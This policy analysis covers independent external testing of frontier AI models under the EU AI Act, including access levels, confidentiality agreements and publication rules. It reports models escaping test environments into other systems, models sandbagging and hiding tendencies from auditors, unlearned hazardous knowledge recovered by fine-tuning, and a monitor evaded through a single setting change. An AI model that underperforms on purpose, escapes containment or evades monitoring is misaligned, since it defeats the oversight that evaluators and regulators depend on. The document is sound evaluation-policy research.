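The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves similar room for disagreement. The Code is voluntary, though most developers of the most advanced models have signed it. It provides for developers, rather than the Commission, to bring in independent external evaluators, who are supposed to get "appropriate" access. That word leaves unclear whether a particular test calls for output probabilities, fine-tuning or a view of the model's internals. A developer could honestly consider an unfiltered API appropriate for a test of biological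 knowledge, while the evaluator believes that only fine-tuning would reveal a dormant ability. Charnock and colleagues propose using their access levels, AL1 to AL3, to define "appropriate."

The AI Office has also asked experts to help decide what qualifications and independence these evaluators need, in a European Commission call for workshop participants. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had sent companies guidance on conducting external evaluations along with its information requests. She said such work needs a high level of expertise and enough time, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Virkkunen describes external testing as an obligation under the Act. The workshop call presents it more cautiously, as part of the Code, which is a way to demonstrate compliance.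 A developer that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that it complies by other means.

### What the Commission has done since August

The first requests went out within weeks of the powers taking effect. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Virkkunen later said that about ten developers of the most advanced models were asked about safety and about 20 companies about copyright and training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives a later date, 29 August, and reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions alone, which conflicts with Virkkunen's figure of about 20. The safety questions covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of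 models after release. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

OpenAI and Anthropic received requests. Over the summer, models from both companies had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about developers losing control of their models.

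On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies more questions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, which took place in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. All the companies had already answered the August questions, and the AI Office was still analysing their replies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her saying that enforcement always begins with information requests and that investigations could follow. She did not mention an evaluation under Article 92, and there was no public sign of one by December.

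Virkkunen's complaint that the Commission lacks a complete picture is close to the compliance ground for an evaluation. The Commission may still have good reasons to wait. Its questions are mostly about what happened inside the companies in the summer, and it would probably learn more about that from the companies' records than from a new test of the model.

### Does the power reach unreleased models?

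Some lawyers make a more basic objection, arguing that the Act's exemption for research puts testing before release outside the Commission's powers, as Constantin reports. Because the summer's incidents happened during tests, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented them as a trial of the law's limits. Virkkunen has responded publicly that companies must always report incidents to the Commission and that she wants to know more about these ones, which doesn't address the legal argument.

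Whether the Commission can demand access before release matters for a pilot, because a test is most useful while its result can still affect the release. Parts of the law support the Commission. Developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. It also has an urgent power to keep a model off the market, which would be odd if its authority began only on the day of sale. But a duty to notify the Commission about a model is much weaker than a duty to provide the model for testing, and a court may have to decide how far the exemption goes.

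A developer could also avoid the question of access by keeping a model out of Europe, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model has little effect if the model isn't sold there.

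## How much access does each kind of test need?

Charnock and colleagues designed their access levels to turn "appropriate" access into something a developer and an evaluator can check item by item.

### AL1, AL2 and AL3

Each access level in their scheme specifies what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how long the test lasts.

A model's visible reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text it writes while working towards an answer. Filters, or classifiers, are separate programs that block dangerous questions or answers. Activations are the numbers that pass through the network as it processes an input, and gradients show how a small change to each part of the network would change the result.

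| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Questions and answers; helpful-only versions; versions saved during training; visible reasoning; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; output probabilities; control over how the model picks words; the filters' verdicts | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any objective; the filters themselves |
| Information | Sensitive topics in the training data; system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and tools; brief assurances about internal tests; how the filters work | Settings used in the released product; detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds |
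| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk | A significant jump in capability | A large jump when release depends on the result, or when privacy tools make the access safe |
| Proposed match to the Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" methods |

AL1 already gives an evaluator far more than a customer gets. Charnock and colleagues label its information "minimal", yet it includes the design of the filters and figures on their performance, which they class as "substantial" elsewhere in the paper. They also let developers mix levels, so a company worried about its trade secrets could share few documents and allow deeper access to the model instead. But one kind of access can't fully replace another, because a hidden trigger planted in a model is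 very hard to find by asking it questions, even for an evaluator who has read all the documentation.

Charnock and colleagues proposed the match to the Code themselves, and it has no legal force. The Code does not list access methods for any of the three standards it mentions, so they had to infer much of what AL1 contains. For example, the Code tells developers to give outside evaluators visible reasoning and the model versions with the fewest safeguards for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues conclude that evaluators should get the same access before release, because the security risks are similar. That is reasonable, but a developer could reply that the drafters would have stated this requirement if they had intended it. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that meeting "best practice" may not be enough to comply with the Code.

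They based the levels on what companies had made public by January 2026. At that point, they found no developer that had disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires. OpenAI's November pilot, in which assessors may see training data and source code, could already have changed that.

### Can the model do something dangerous?

Black-box access is often enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability. If the model gives correct instructions for growing a dangerous virus, it has the knowledge, and nobody needs to look at its activations. A poor answer is harder to interpret, because no finite number of questions can show that the model lacks the ability. Casper and colleagues built much of their case on this asymmetry in 2024, when the known outside audits of leading closed models relied mainly on black-box access.

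A poor answer from a helpful-only model is unlikely to be a refusal, and visible reasoning may show whether the model tried and got stuck or withheld an answer it knew. Neither kind of access helps much if the developer has trained the model to suppress the knowledge itself.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested that situation in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They took a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology with eight methods of "unlearning", a kind of training meant for that purpose. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published by another team, for a total of 65 models. Then they tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the model's input and six that tampered with its internals, including fine-tuning.

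The original model answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice biology questions correctly. After the most successful unlearning method, it scored 26%, about what guessing would give. The best input attack raised the score only to 28%, so a black-box tester would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 66%. Fine-tuning matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models, and an unpublished input attack from AISI on 60. It took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples.

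The fine-tuning can't have taught the model much biology, because it raised the original model's score by just one percentage point. The best input attack did better on that model, at 75%. In this experiment, deeper access made little difference unless someone had suppressed the knowledge. A regulator therefore has the strongest reason to ask for fine-tuning access when a developer claims to have removed a dangerous ability.

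All 65 models descend from one small model, and Che and colleagues accept that other models may behave differently. *TamperBench* (2026) collects tampering attacks and standard tests in one toolkit, which should make it easier to repeat such work on other open models. Repeating it on a closed frontier model would require the developer's cooperation.

### Do the safeguards hold?

To test safeguards, the evaluator needs the version customers will use, with its filters switched on. A helpful-only model is unsuitable for this, so a regulator that wants to know about both abilities and safeguards needs at least two versions.

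Black-box access is enough to show that safeguards can fail, since the evaluator only has to get a dangerous answer past them. Finding out why an attempt failed can require more access. A filter may have blocked the question, the model may have refused it, or the model may have answered and a second filter stopped the reply. These can look the same from outside, but a product that relies on one filter is much more fragile than one with three working layers. AL1 lets the evaluator switch the filters off, AL2 shows what each filter decided, and AL3 allows tests on the filters alone.

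With access to gradients, a program can search for weaknesses more systematically by calculating which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to a forbidden answer. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and Casper and colleagues argue that a human tester would be very unlikely to find them. Evaluators without gradients can still get some of this benefit, because an attack developed on an open model sometimes works on a closed one. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

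Che and colleagues also tried their attacks on nine versions of Llama, eight of which had extra training to refuse harmful requests. Tampering could defeat the safety training of all nine. The developer of a closed model can object that customers can't tamper with weights they don't have. Che and colleagues answer that engineers test a building under loads well above those they expect. In their unlearning experiments, tampering results also helped predict how badly a model would do against the worst input attack. Adding those results modestly raised the correlation between prediction and outcome, from 0.77 to 0.83. This supports using fine-tuning to build in a safety margin, but a regulator shouldn't present the result as a forecast of what customers will be able to do.

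### Does the model behave deceptively?

A model that "sandbags" deceives its evaluators by performing worse than it can, which would undermine every other test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a joint project of AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used a blind contest to test whether evaluators could catch this. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability, and a second team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

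The second team first had 160 person-hours to question the models, read transcripts and use probes, which are simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three honest ones. The probes detected deception in one model but also raised false alarms, and the team didn't know how far to trust them. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the team found the sandbagging model it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five correctly.

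Training was much better at recovering the hidden ability than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on a single worked example of a correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance on that task. It sometimes improved the honest models as well, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This is still useful to a regulator that mainly wants to know what a model can do, because it can measure the ability without proving deception. Taylor and colleagues warn that real sandbagging may be harder to undo than the kind they built, and a contest with one team of investigators can't give reliable success rates.

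A larger experiment found less benefit from looking inside the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have a hidden tendency, such as flattering users or favouring a country, and to deny it when asked. They then gave an AI agent different tools and let it investigate each model 16 times with each tool.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the tendency in 35.5% of runs. With the three best tools, all black-box, it did so in between 51.6% and 58.0% of runs. These tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts and could do things a chat page doesn't allow, such as writing the first words of the model's reply. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models that was easier to audit, but on harder models they often didn't help or made the results worse.

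A skilled human team might still do better with white-box tools. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to use good evidence when a tool supplied it. The scoring was generous, since the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. That standard would be too loose for a regulator making accusations against a developer. Still, the experiment gives good reason not to assume that access to activations will expose a deceptive model.

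Visible reasoning is easier to provide and may reveal a plan to mislead. Finding no such plan is weak evidence that the model isn't misleading evaluators, because a model can learn to underperform without writing down that it is doing so. Casper and colleagues also note that language models' explanations of their decisions often don't match how they reached them.

### Is the developer's safety claim true?

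Some claims are about the company more than the model. A developer might say that it removed dangerous biology papers from the training data, or that its own tests found no serious risk. Questioning the model could disprove the first claim if the model recites the papers, but a regulator needs the company's records to confirm either one.

Even a careful analysis can go wrong without information about how a model was trained. Bucknall and Trager describe one author who tried to explain a model's odd behaviour by assuming that the developer had trained it on human feedback. After publication, credible sources told him that the developer hadn't. Eight of the 12 researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed complained about a lack of this kind of information.

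The least a developer can offer is an assurance. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI told METR its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This is useful, but METR still had to take OpenAI's word for it. With the full reports and transcripts, an evaluator could check whether the company stopped testing before it had brought out the model's full ability, or tested the model only with its safeguards on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

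*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits by how far the auditor has to rely on the company. Its four "assurance levels" measure confidence in the audit's conclusion, whereas AL1 to AL3 describe what the evaluator receives. The higher assurance levels require evidence that no test of a model could supply, such as interviews with staff and records of how the company made its decisions and used its computers. At the top level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think that the best current practice reaches the lowest level and that the top two aren't feasible yet. A first pilot should therefore verify a few specific claims and not try to certify that a developer is honest.

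### What an evaluator can do in a week

Apollo Research and AISI reportedly had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would fall short of AL1 no matter how good the rest of their access was.

The sandbagging contest gives an idea of how much a team can do in a week. In its first phase, the team had 160 person-hours, or one working week for four people, and got four of the five models wrong. It had prepared most of its methods beforehand, since its hours were counted only from when the models arrived. A regulator can save time by building its tests on an open model first, but it can't prepare for unexpected results.

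Evaluators with a month can repair failed tests, design new ones, build the software that lets the model use tools, and repeat questions often enough to catch rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 500 attempts, an evaluator who asks 100 times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it. Output probabilities reduce the number of attempts needed because the evaluator can estimate how likely an answer is without waiting for it to appear.

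The usefulness of deeper access depends partly on how much time an evaluator has. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a large model well requires settings that developers may spend weeks or months finding. An evaluator who is allowed to fine-tune a model but has only one week and no help from the developer would struggle to do it well. The developer could save the evaluator much of that time by sharing its own code and settings.

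Longer tests take more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. Even a long test's findings can go out of date as the developer changes the model, so Brundage and colleagues suggest listing, with every finding, the conditions under which it stops being valid.

### The least access that works, or the most?

Bucknall and Trager recommended giving outsiders the least access sufficient for their work, which in 2023 was often very little. Of the 66 safety papers they reviewed, 15 were about evaluation. Five of those 15 relied entirely on an API, compared with only one of the other 51. The researchers they interviewed agreed that asking a model questions was enough for many evaluations at the time, but thought it might not be for later models.

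Another advantage of black-box tests, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, is that they don't depend on how a model works inside, so a regulator could run the same test on every developer's model and compare the results. Companies have also argued for black-box testing. Casper and colleagues describe as unsubstantiated a claim Google made in 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, that testing inputs and outputs would always be better than direct access to source code.

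One argument for deep access by default is that evaluators often can't tell in advance what they will need. An evaluator who asked only for prompt access would have cleared most of the models whose unlearning Che and colleagues undid with a few steps of training. *Model access for third-parties*, an online forum post, argues that outsiders should have the same access to models as a laboratory's own staff, mainly so that they can direct large amounts of AI labour at safety work. That is a good argument for giving researchers this access, but a regulator that needs to settle one question about one model can't rely on it. Charnock and colleagues take a middle position. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers today and treat AL3 as experimental.

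The least-access principle is the better starting point for a pilot, provided that what counts as "sufficient" access depends on the test's result as well as its question. If a test at AL1 clearly demonstrates a dangerous ability, no further access is needed. A reassuring result at AL1 is much weaker evidence, so if the release depends on it, the regulator should be able to fine-tune the model before accepting the result. The developer would need to have the fine-tuning interface ready on the first day, because building one could take most of the 20 business days.

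## Whose secrets are at risk, and what must a confidentiality agreement settle?

The deeper and longer an evaluator's access, the more chances there are for a secret to leak. A confidentiality agreement sets the legal terms for who may see, keep, share and publish what the two sides exchange in a test. Before writing one, the parties need to know what could go wrong. The RUSI report of May 2026 lists the dangers in detail, though mostly from the developer's side.

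### Seven ways to lose control of a model

Hurel and colleagues sort the security risks of outside access into seven categories:

- Model theft: someone gets a working copy, either by taking the weights or by "distillation", which means training a new model on large numbers of the original's answers.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about the training methods and data to build a similar model.
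- Model manipulation: someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a hidden trigger.
- Safety bypass, or jailbreak: someone tricks an unaltered model into ignoring its safeguards.
- Accidental exposure: a mistake or poor protection reveals sensitive material.
- Credential compromise: an attacker gets in with an evaluator's stolen login.
- Access persistence: an evaluator's access stays open after the test and someone exploits it.

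They add "weaponisation", the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of the other risks.

Their Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each of these risks. A "high" rating means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. "Medium" means the access makes the harm meaningfully easier, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The ratings differ a good deal between an evaluator who can ask the model questions and one who can change its internals.

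| Risk | Asking questions | Changing the internals |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | N/A |
| Model manipulation | N/A | High |
| Safety bypass | High | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider changing a model's internals the riskiest type of access overall. They give fine-tuning and full power to edit the weights the same ratings within this category, which is too coarse for a pilot. An evaluator who fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's own computers can't plant anything in the version customers use, and the developer can delete the copy afterwards. Hurel and colleagues do list "sandboxed fine-tuning" among their safeguards, but the ratings don't show how much it helps.

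The ratings also don't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. Asking questions is rated "high" for safety bypass because a jailbreak consists of questions, and any paying customer can ask those. An evaluator's job is often to break the safeguards, so the agreement has to allow this and settle what happens to a jailbreak that works.

The matrix is based mostly on expert judgement. Hurel and colleagues drew on 39 experts, largely through three online workshops, and Google supported the project. They call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. The matrix is also inconsistent with the rest of the report in at least one place. An earlier table links access to a model's tools and login tokens with credential compromise, but the matrix marks that combination "N/A".

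None of their real-world examples shows an outside evaluator leaking a closed model it was testing, and most don't involve testing. In 2025, thieves stole login tokens from a chatbot supplier and used them to reach its clients' data. A contractor for Anthropic left a folder of training guidance open to anyone. The closest case to a leak by an evaluator is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full weights appeared on a file-sharing network. But Meta had handed over copies, which structured access is meant to avoid.

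### What the matrix leaves out

Hurel and colleagues excluded government regulators from their study, so they don't consider leaks from a regulator. A regulator's files can reach the public through information requests, court cases and other agencies, even if nobody steals them. A private evaluator has fewer obligations to disclose its files.

They also pay little attention to the evaluator's secrets. The matrix covers the accidental release of evaluation methods and findings, but has no category for a developer learning the test questions. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), whose contributors include Google and Singapore's AI safety institute, treats this as half of the problem. The American government takes the same precaution in a new programme, in which developers volunteer their models for testing on data they can't see (NIST, 2026).

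Some of the recommended safeguards make this second problem worse. To prevent theft, Hurel and colleagues suggest that the parties log and review evaluators' sessions and that the developer examine query patterns, but a developer that reads those logs also sees the test. One compromise is to record who connected, when, and how much text they sent and received, without keeping the text. That would catch someone extracting millions of answers, but it would probably miss a tester asking for help with one crime. Secure enclaves, which shield code and data even from the machine's operator, might reduce the need for this compromise.

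Employees' secrets are also at risk. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn that staff may tell an evaluator working inside their company about concerns they haven't raised with management, and that internal message channels mix safety matters with personal information. An agreement that protected only the two organisations could let the company demand the evaluator's interview notes and find out who had complained.

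### What counts as confidential, and what each side may do with it

Developers have a legal reason to want a written definition of what is confidential. Under American federal law (18 U.S.C. § 1839), information is a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. A developer that gave evaluators access without a confidentiality agreement would weaken its claim to trade secret protection.

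The same definition is broad enough that a developer might argue a bad test result is a trade secret, since customers who knew about it would pay less for the model. The agreement should therefore list the developer's secrets, such as weights, code, training data and internal reports, and the evaluator's, such as questions and scoring methods. It should treat findings separately, so that neither side can make them secret just by labelling them. It also needs an exception for anything the evaluator already knew or worked out independently. Without this exception, an evaluator that had tested one company's model might be unable to use its own methods on another's.

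Each side then needs a list of permitted uses. Hurel and colleagues suggest that evaluators promise not to collect answers for distillation or use what they learn to compete with the developer. A ban on trading shares would also be sensible, because a tester may know before investors do that a release will be delayed. The developer should promise that its security staff will read test traffic only to detect attacks, and that nobody will use it for training.

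A regulator can't easily promise to use the results only for the pilot, because it may have a duty to act if it discovers that the developer has broken the law. It can at least state beforehand which findings could lead to enforcement, so that the developer doesn't assume the pilot gives it immunity. Intelligence agencies need a stricter limit on how they use the results, because an attack that a model produces during a test is useful to them. The American framework's terms on use and nondisclosure are unpublished, so they may or may not include such a limit.

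### People and copies

The agreement should name everyone who will have access and require the organisations to vet them. Hurel and colleagues recommend security screening, physical security keys for logging in, and limiting each person's access to what they need. The developer should be able to object to a person but should have to give reasons, because otherwise it could keep out the testers most likely to find problems.

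In addition to listing people, the agreement has to name the AI tools that evaluators may use and where those tools run. Evaluators now use AI too, as the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in did. An evaluator who pasted one developer's transcripts into a rival's chatbot would be giving that rival the developer's secrets.

To protect stored material, Hurel and colleagues suggest environments from which nobody can export data, rules for storing transcripts, logins that expire automatically, and an obligation to destroy data at the end. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) similarly recommends layered defences against insiders, cyberattacks and weak procedures. These defences matter because a contract only helps after a leak if someone notices it.

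Deletion is harder for a government than for a company. US federal records laws forbid agencies to destroy records except under approved schedules, so an official who signed an agreement to delete everything within 30 days might be unable to comply. A regulator that may impose a fine must also preserve its evidence until any appeal is over. The simplest solution is to make fewer copies. Officials can read the developer's documents on the developer's premises and take away only their own notes, and the agreement can set a lawful retention period for those notes. Europe's deletion rule in Article 78 permits this.

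### Other agencies and allied governments

A developer that trusts a testing institute may not trust every agency the institute works with. The usual solution in intelligence sharing is "originator control", which means the recipient needs the supplier's consent to pass information on. A pilot could require the developer's consent to share its documents and the evaluator's consent to share the test questions. Findings about danger need to be easier to share, or the developer could stop one part of a government from warning another.

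Partners don't all need to see the same things. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each of the ten members of an international network of AI safety institutes did in three joint tests. In one test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. The published record doesn't show Kenya running any model. An allied government can thus contribute to a test without receiving the developer's secrets. But it may have to take the result on trust, and Adan and colleagues use the Kenyan case to show that taking part in a test doesn't give a country control over it.

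The agreement should name each allied institute and state what it may receive. The term "international partners" is too vague because it could mean one institute or a dozen intelligence services. A government can also quickly change its view of who counts as a partner, as the White House's request to keep new models from Britain's AISI showed.

### Can the public ask for the documents?

A public body can't contract out of freedom-of-information law. If someone requests a document, officials must apply the statute whatever they promised the developer, though the promise can still affect their decision.

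In the United States, Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person". The Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. A written assurance in the agreement therefore strengthens the developer's position. Executive Order 12600 also requires agencies to warn a company before releasing its confidential commercial information, so that the company can object.

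Exemption 4 is much less useful for protecting the test. Questions that federal employees wrote themselves were not obtained from a person outside the government, so the agency would need another exemption, such as the one for classified information. Questions from a contractor might qualify for Exemption 4. An agency should settle whether an exemption would cover its questions before it builds an expensive unclassified set.

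British law makes a similar distinction. Section 41 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information that an authority got from someone else, if that person could sue for breach of confidence over its release. Section 43 covers trade secrets and harm to commercial interests, but officials must weigh the public interest in disclosure. AISI is part of a government department, so these rules apply to it. It could try to protect dangerous test questions under the national security exemption.

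Regulation 1049/2001 protects commercial interests and "the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits" in documents held by the European Commission, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. The second protection suits a test well because it could cover the Commission's own test questions.

Courts can also compel disclosure. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that board minutes and incident reports may become open to legal demands once a company has shared them, which makes companies reluctant to share. The agreement can't override a court order, but it can require whoever receives one to tell the other side immediately, where the law allows, and to hand over no more than the court requires.

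### Conflicts, later jobs and the cost of a leak

An evaluator's staff should declare any shares in developers, and any contracts or job offers from them, before the test and update the declaration during it. Later employment is harder to regulate because few people can do this work. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest contractual cooling-off periods, which delay a move to a competitor.

Existing ethics law only partly covers testers who move to rival laboratories. In the United States, 18 U.S.C. § 207 bars former federal employees for life from representing others before the government on a specific matter they worked on personally and substantially. It doesn't stop a government tester from joining a rival laboratory, where they could use what they saw. A long ban on such moves might deter good people from becoming testers, so a reasonable starting point for negotiations would be a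 six-month ban for those who saw training methods and no ban for those who only asked the model questions.

The agreement has to settle who must report a leaked secret, to whom and how quickly, and who pays for the leak. Hurel and colleagues recommend requiring notice of breaches and assessing the evaluator's security before it gets access. Under the US Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905), a federal employee who discloses trade secrets without authority can face up to a year in prison.

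Compensation depends heavily on what the government promised. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker's trade secrets were property, and that the government could owe compensation for disclosing data that a statute had explicitly promised to keep confidential. The company had no such claim for data it submitted without that promise. Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to compensate for damage caused by its institutions. A developer could sue under that article, but it would have to prove its losses and that the Commission was at fault for the leak.

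A small non-profit evaluator could never cover the loss if frontier weights were stolen, so unlimited liability would drive it away. A liability cap backed by insurance, with an exception for deliberate misuse, is more realistic. Evaluators also need protection from the developer. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or receiving legal threats, which has led to calls for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish good-faith research.

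The agreement also needs a remedy for leaks of the evaluator's test questions to the developer. If the developer's staff see the questions and the model is later trained on them, compensation won't make the test valid again. The agreement could require the developer to pay for replacement questions and allow the evaluator to disregard the affected scores.

### When a test reveals an urgent danger

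Ordinary confidentiality terms can be dangerous if a test finds something that could hurt people within days. The agreement should define such a finding, name contacts who will answer at any hour, and set a deadline for telling them. Hurel and colleagues suggest that evaluators have a fixed number of hours to tell the developer about dangerous "dual-use" abilities, which have both peaceful and harmful uses.

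The developer shouldn't be the only one told about serious concerns. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose that these go to a senior employee responsible for safety and, if they remain unresolved, to the board or another oversight body. They also propose that, as embedded assessments mature, particularly serious concerns go to the government when other mechanisms have failed. This order makes sense for a weakness in the company's internal monitoring, but it is too slow for a flaw that criminals could already be exploiting. An urgent finding should go to the developer and the responsible authority at the same time.

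American law gives individuals some protection if the agreement fails. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), a person can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. But a model can be very dangerous without anyone having broken the law, so the agreement needs its own exception for urgent danger.

### Who decides what the public learns?

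A developer and an evaluator can agree on every clause so far and still disagree about publication. The parties have three main options.

| Rule | Developer's power | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer approval | Can block or delay publication | May encourage the developer to share more | An unwelcome result can disappear |
| Fixed review period, redactions only | Can remove agreed types of secret before a deadline | The finding comes out on time | The parties may dispute what counts as a secret |
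| Public summary with a confidential annex | Depends on who controls the summary | Authorities get the full evidence | The public can't check the summary against the evidence |

An arrangement between Scale AI and the American institute left disclosure entirely to developers, who could have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the institute. Scale presented this as a way to encourage voluntary testing, and it may well do that. But it would be a poor rule for a regulator, because the developers with the worst results would have the most reason to withhold them.

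Charnock, Williams and colleagues prefer detailed public reports, published at least quarterly for continuous assessments. The developer would see each report first and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction affected the conclusions. Otherwise, readers couldn't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contained a server address or the main finding.

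Advance review can also improve a report. OpenAI initially planned to host the Hugging Face investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, for two days. After they wrote early versions of their report, the company agreed to two more visits so that they could clear up questions and fix limitations. A review period therefore needs time for factual corrections and a date after which the evaluator can publish without a reply, so that a slow review can't block publication.

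Evaluators can publish detailed findings even from sensitive work. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR reported that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and let it avoid the monitoring entirely. Readers could see what had gone wrong without access to Anthropic's code.

A confidential annex is better suited to material that would help an attacker or ruin a test. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default, giving enough detail for others to judge an evaluation and, where feasible, repeat it. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the paper mentions an exception for "selective disclosure", under which evaluators withhold dangerous datasets and methods of breaking safeguards.

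A pilot should combine the fixed review period with the annex. The evaluator would write the public report, the developer would have a few weeks to propose redactions from an agreed list, and the regulator would receive everything. Someone outside both organisations would need to settle disputes, since the developer and the evaluator will probably never agree on how narrowly to interpret the developer's right to redact.

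### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has tried to define what makes a test independent in a standard called AEF-1. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists it as "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations", with a first version last updated in December 2025. A shared definition is becoming more useful as laws refer to independent review. For example, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance.

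According to Adan and colleagues, AEF-1 sets conditions in four areas:

- Access: the evaluator can at least put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally can see its internals.
- Resources: there is enough time for a thorough assessment and enough computing power to explore and repeat tests.
- Independence: the evaluator controls the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.
- Transparency: the evaluator is open about its methods.

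The independence condition has the clearest consequence for a confidentiality agreement, because an evaluator whose report needs the developer's approval doesn't control how it presents the results. The standard seems to allow a developer to remove a password or a line of code, but not to soften a conclusion. The transparency condition conflicts slightly with the need to keep questions secret, but an evaluator can describe the type of task, the number of attempts and the scoring without publishing the questions.

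AEF-1's access condition is modest. Open-ended questions alone give an evaluator less than AL1 access, so a test could meet the AEF-1 minimum and still be too shallow to support a reassuring result.

AEF-1 also applies to one evaluation at a time. Adan and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover whether the evaluator could get the same access again on its own terms. An evaluator might freely publish a damning report and then find that no developer will work with it. That evaluation would still count as independent, but the next evaluator would have a reason to soften its criticism.

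The forum's standard, AEF-1, and RUSI's framework are not entirely independent evidence of what the field wants, because at least three AEF-1 authors (Conrad Stosz, Charles Foster and George Balston) also took part in RUSI's taskforce. A regulator could still use AEF-1 as a checklist for its contractors and add its own rules on public records and enforcement, which a standard for third-party evaluators wasn't designed to settle.

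### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a regulator is testing Calder-9, an unreleased model from a developer called Calder. On the eighth day, the model finds a previously unknown flaw in a remote-access product that many hospitals use, and writes a working attack. The test ran on an isolated copy of the product, so nobody has been hurt.

| When | Who learns | What they learn | What they don't get |
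|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | The named testers and their supervisor | Everything | – |
| Within 24 hours | Calder's security contact and the regulator's duty officer | The model version, what it did and how serious it is | The other test questions |
| Within 48 hours | The product's maker and the national cyber agency | The flaw and how to reproduce it | The names of Calder and the model |
| Within a week | Calder's head of safety and its board | The full transcript of this task | The other test questions |
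| Within two weeks | Allied institutes named in the agreement | The type of attack and its severity | The working attack |
| After the repair, or 90 days after the warning to the maker | The public | The finding, the model's developer and what Calder did about it | The working attack and the questions |

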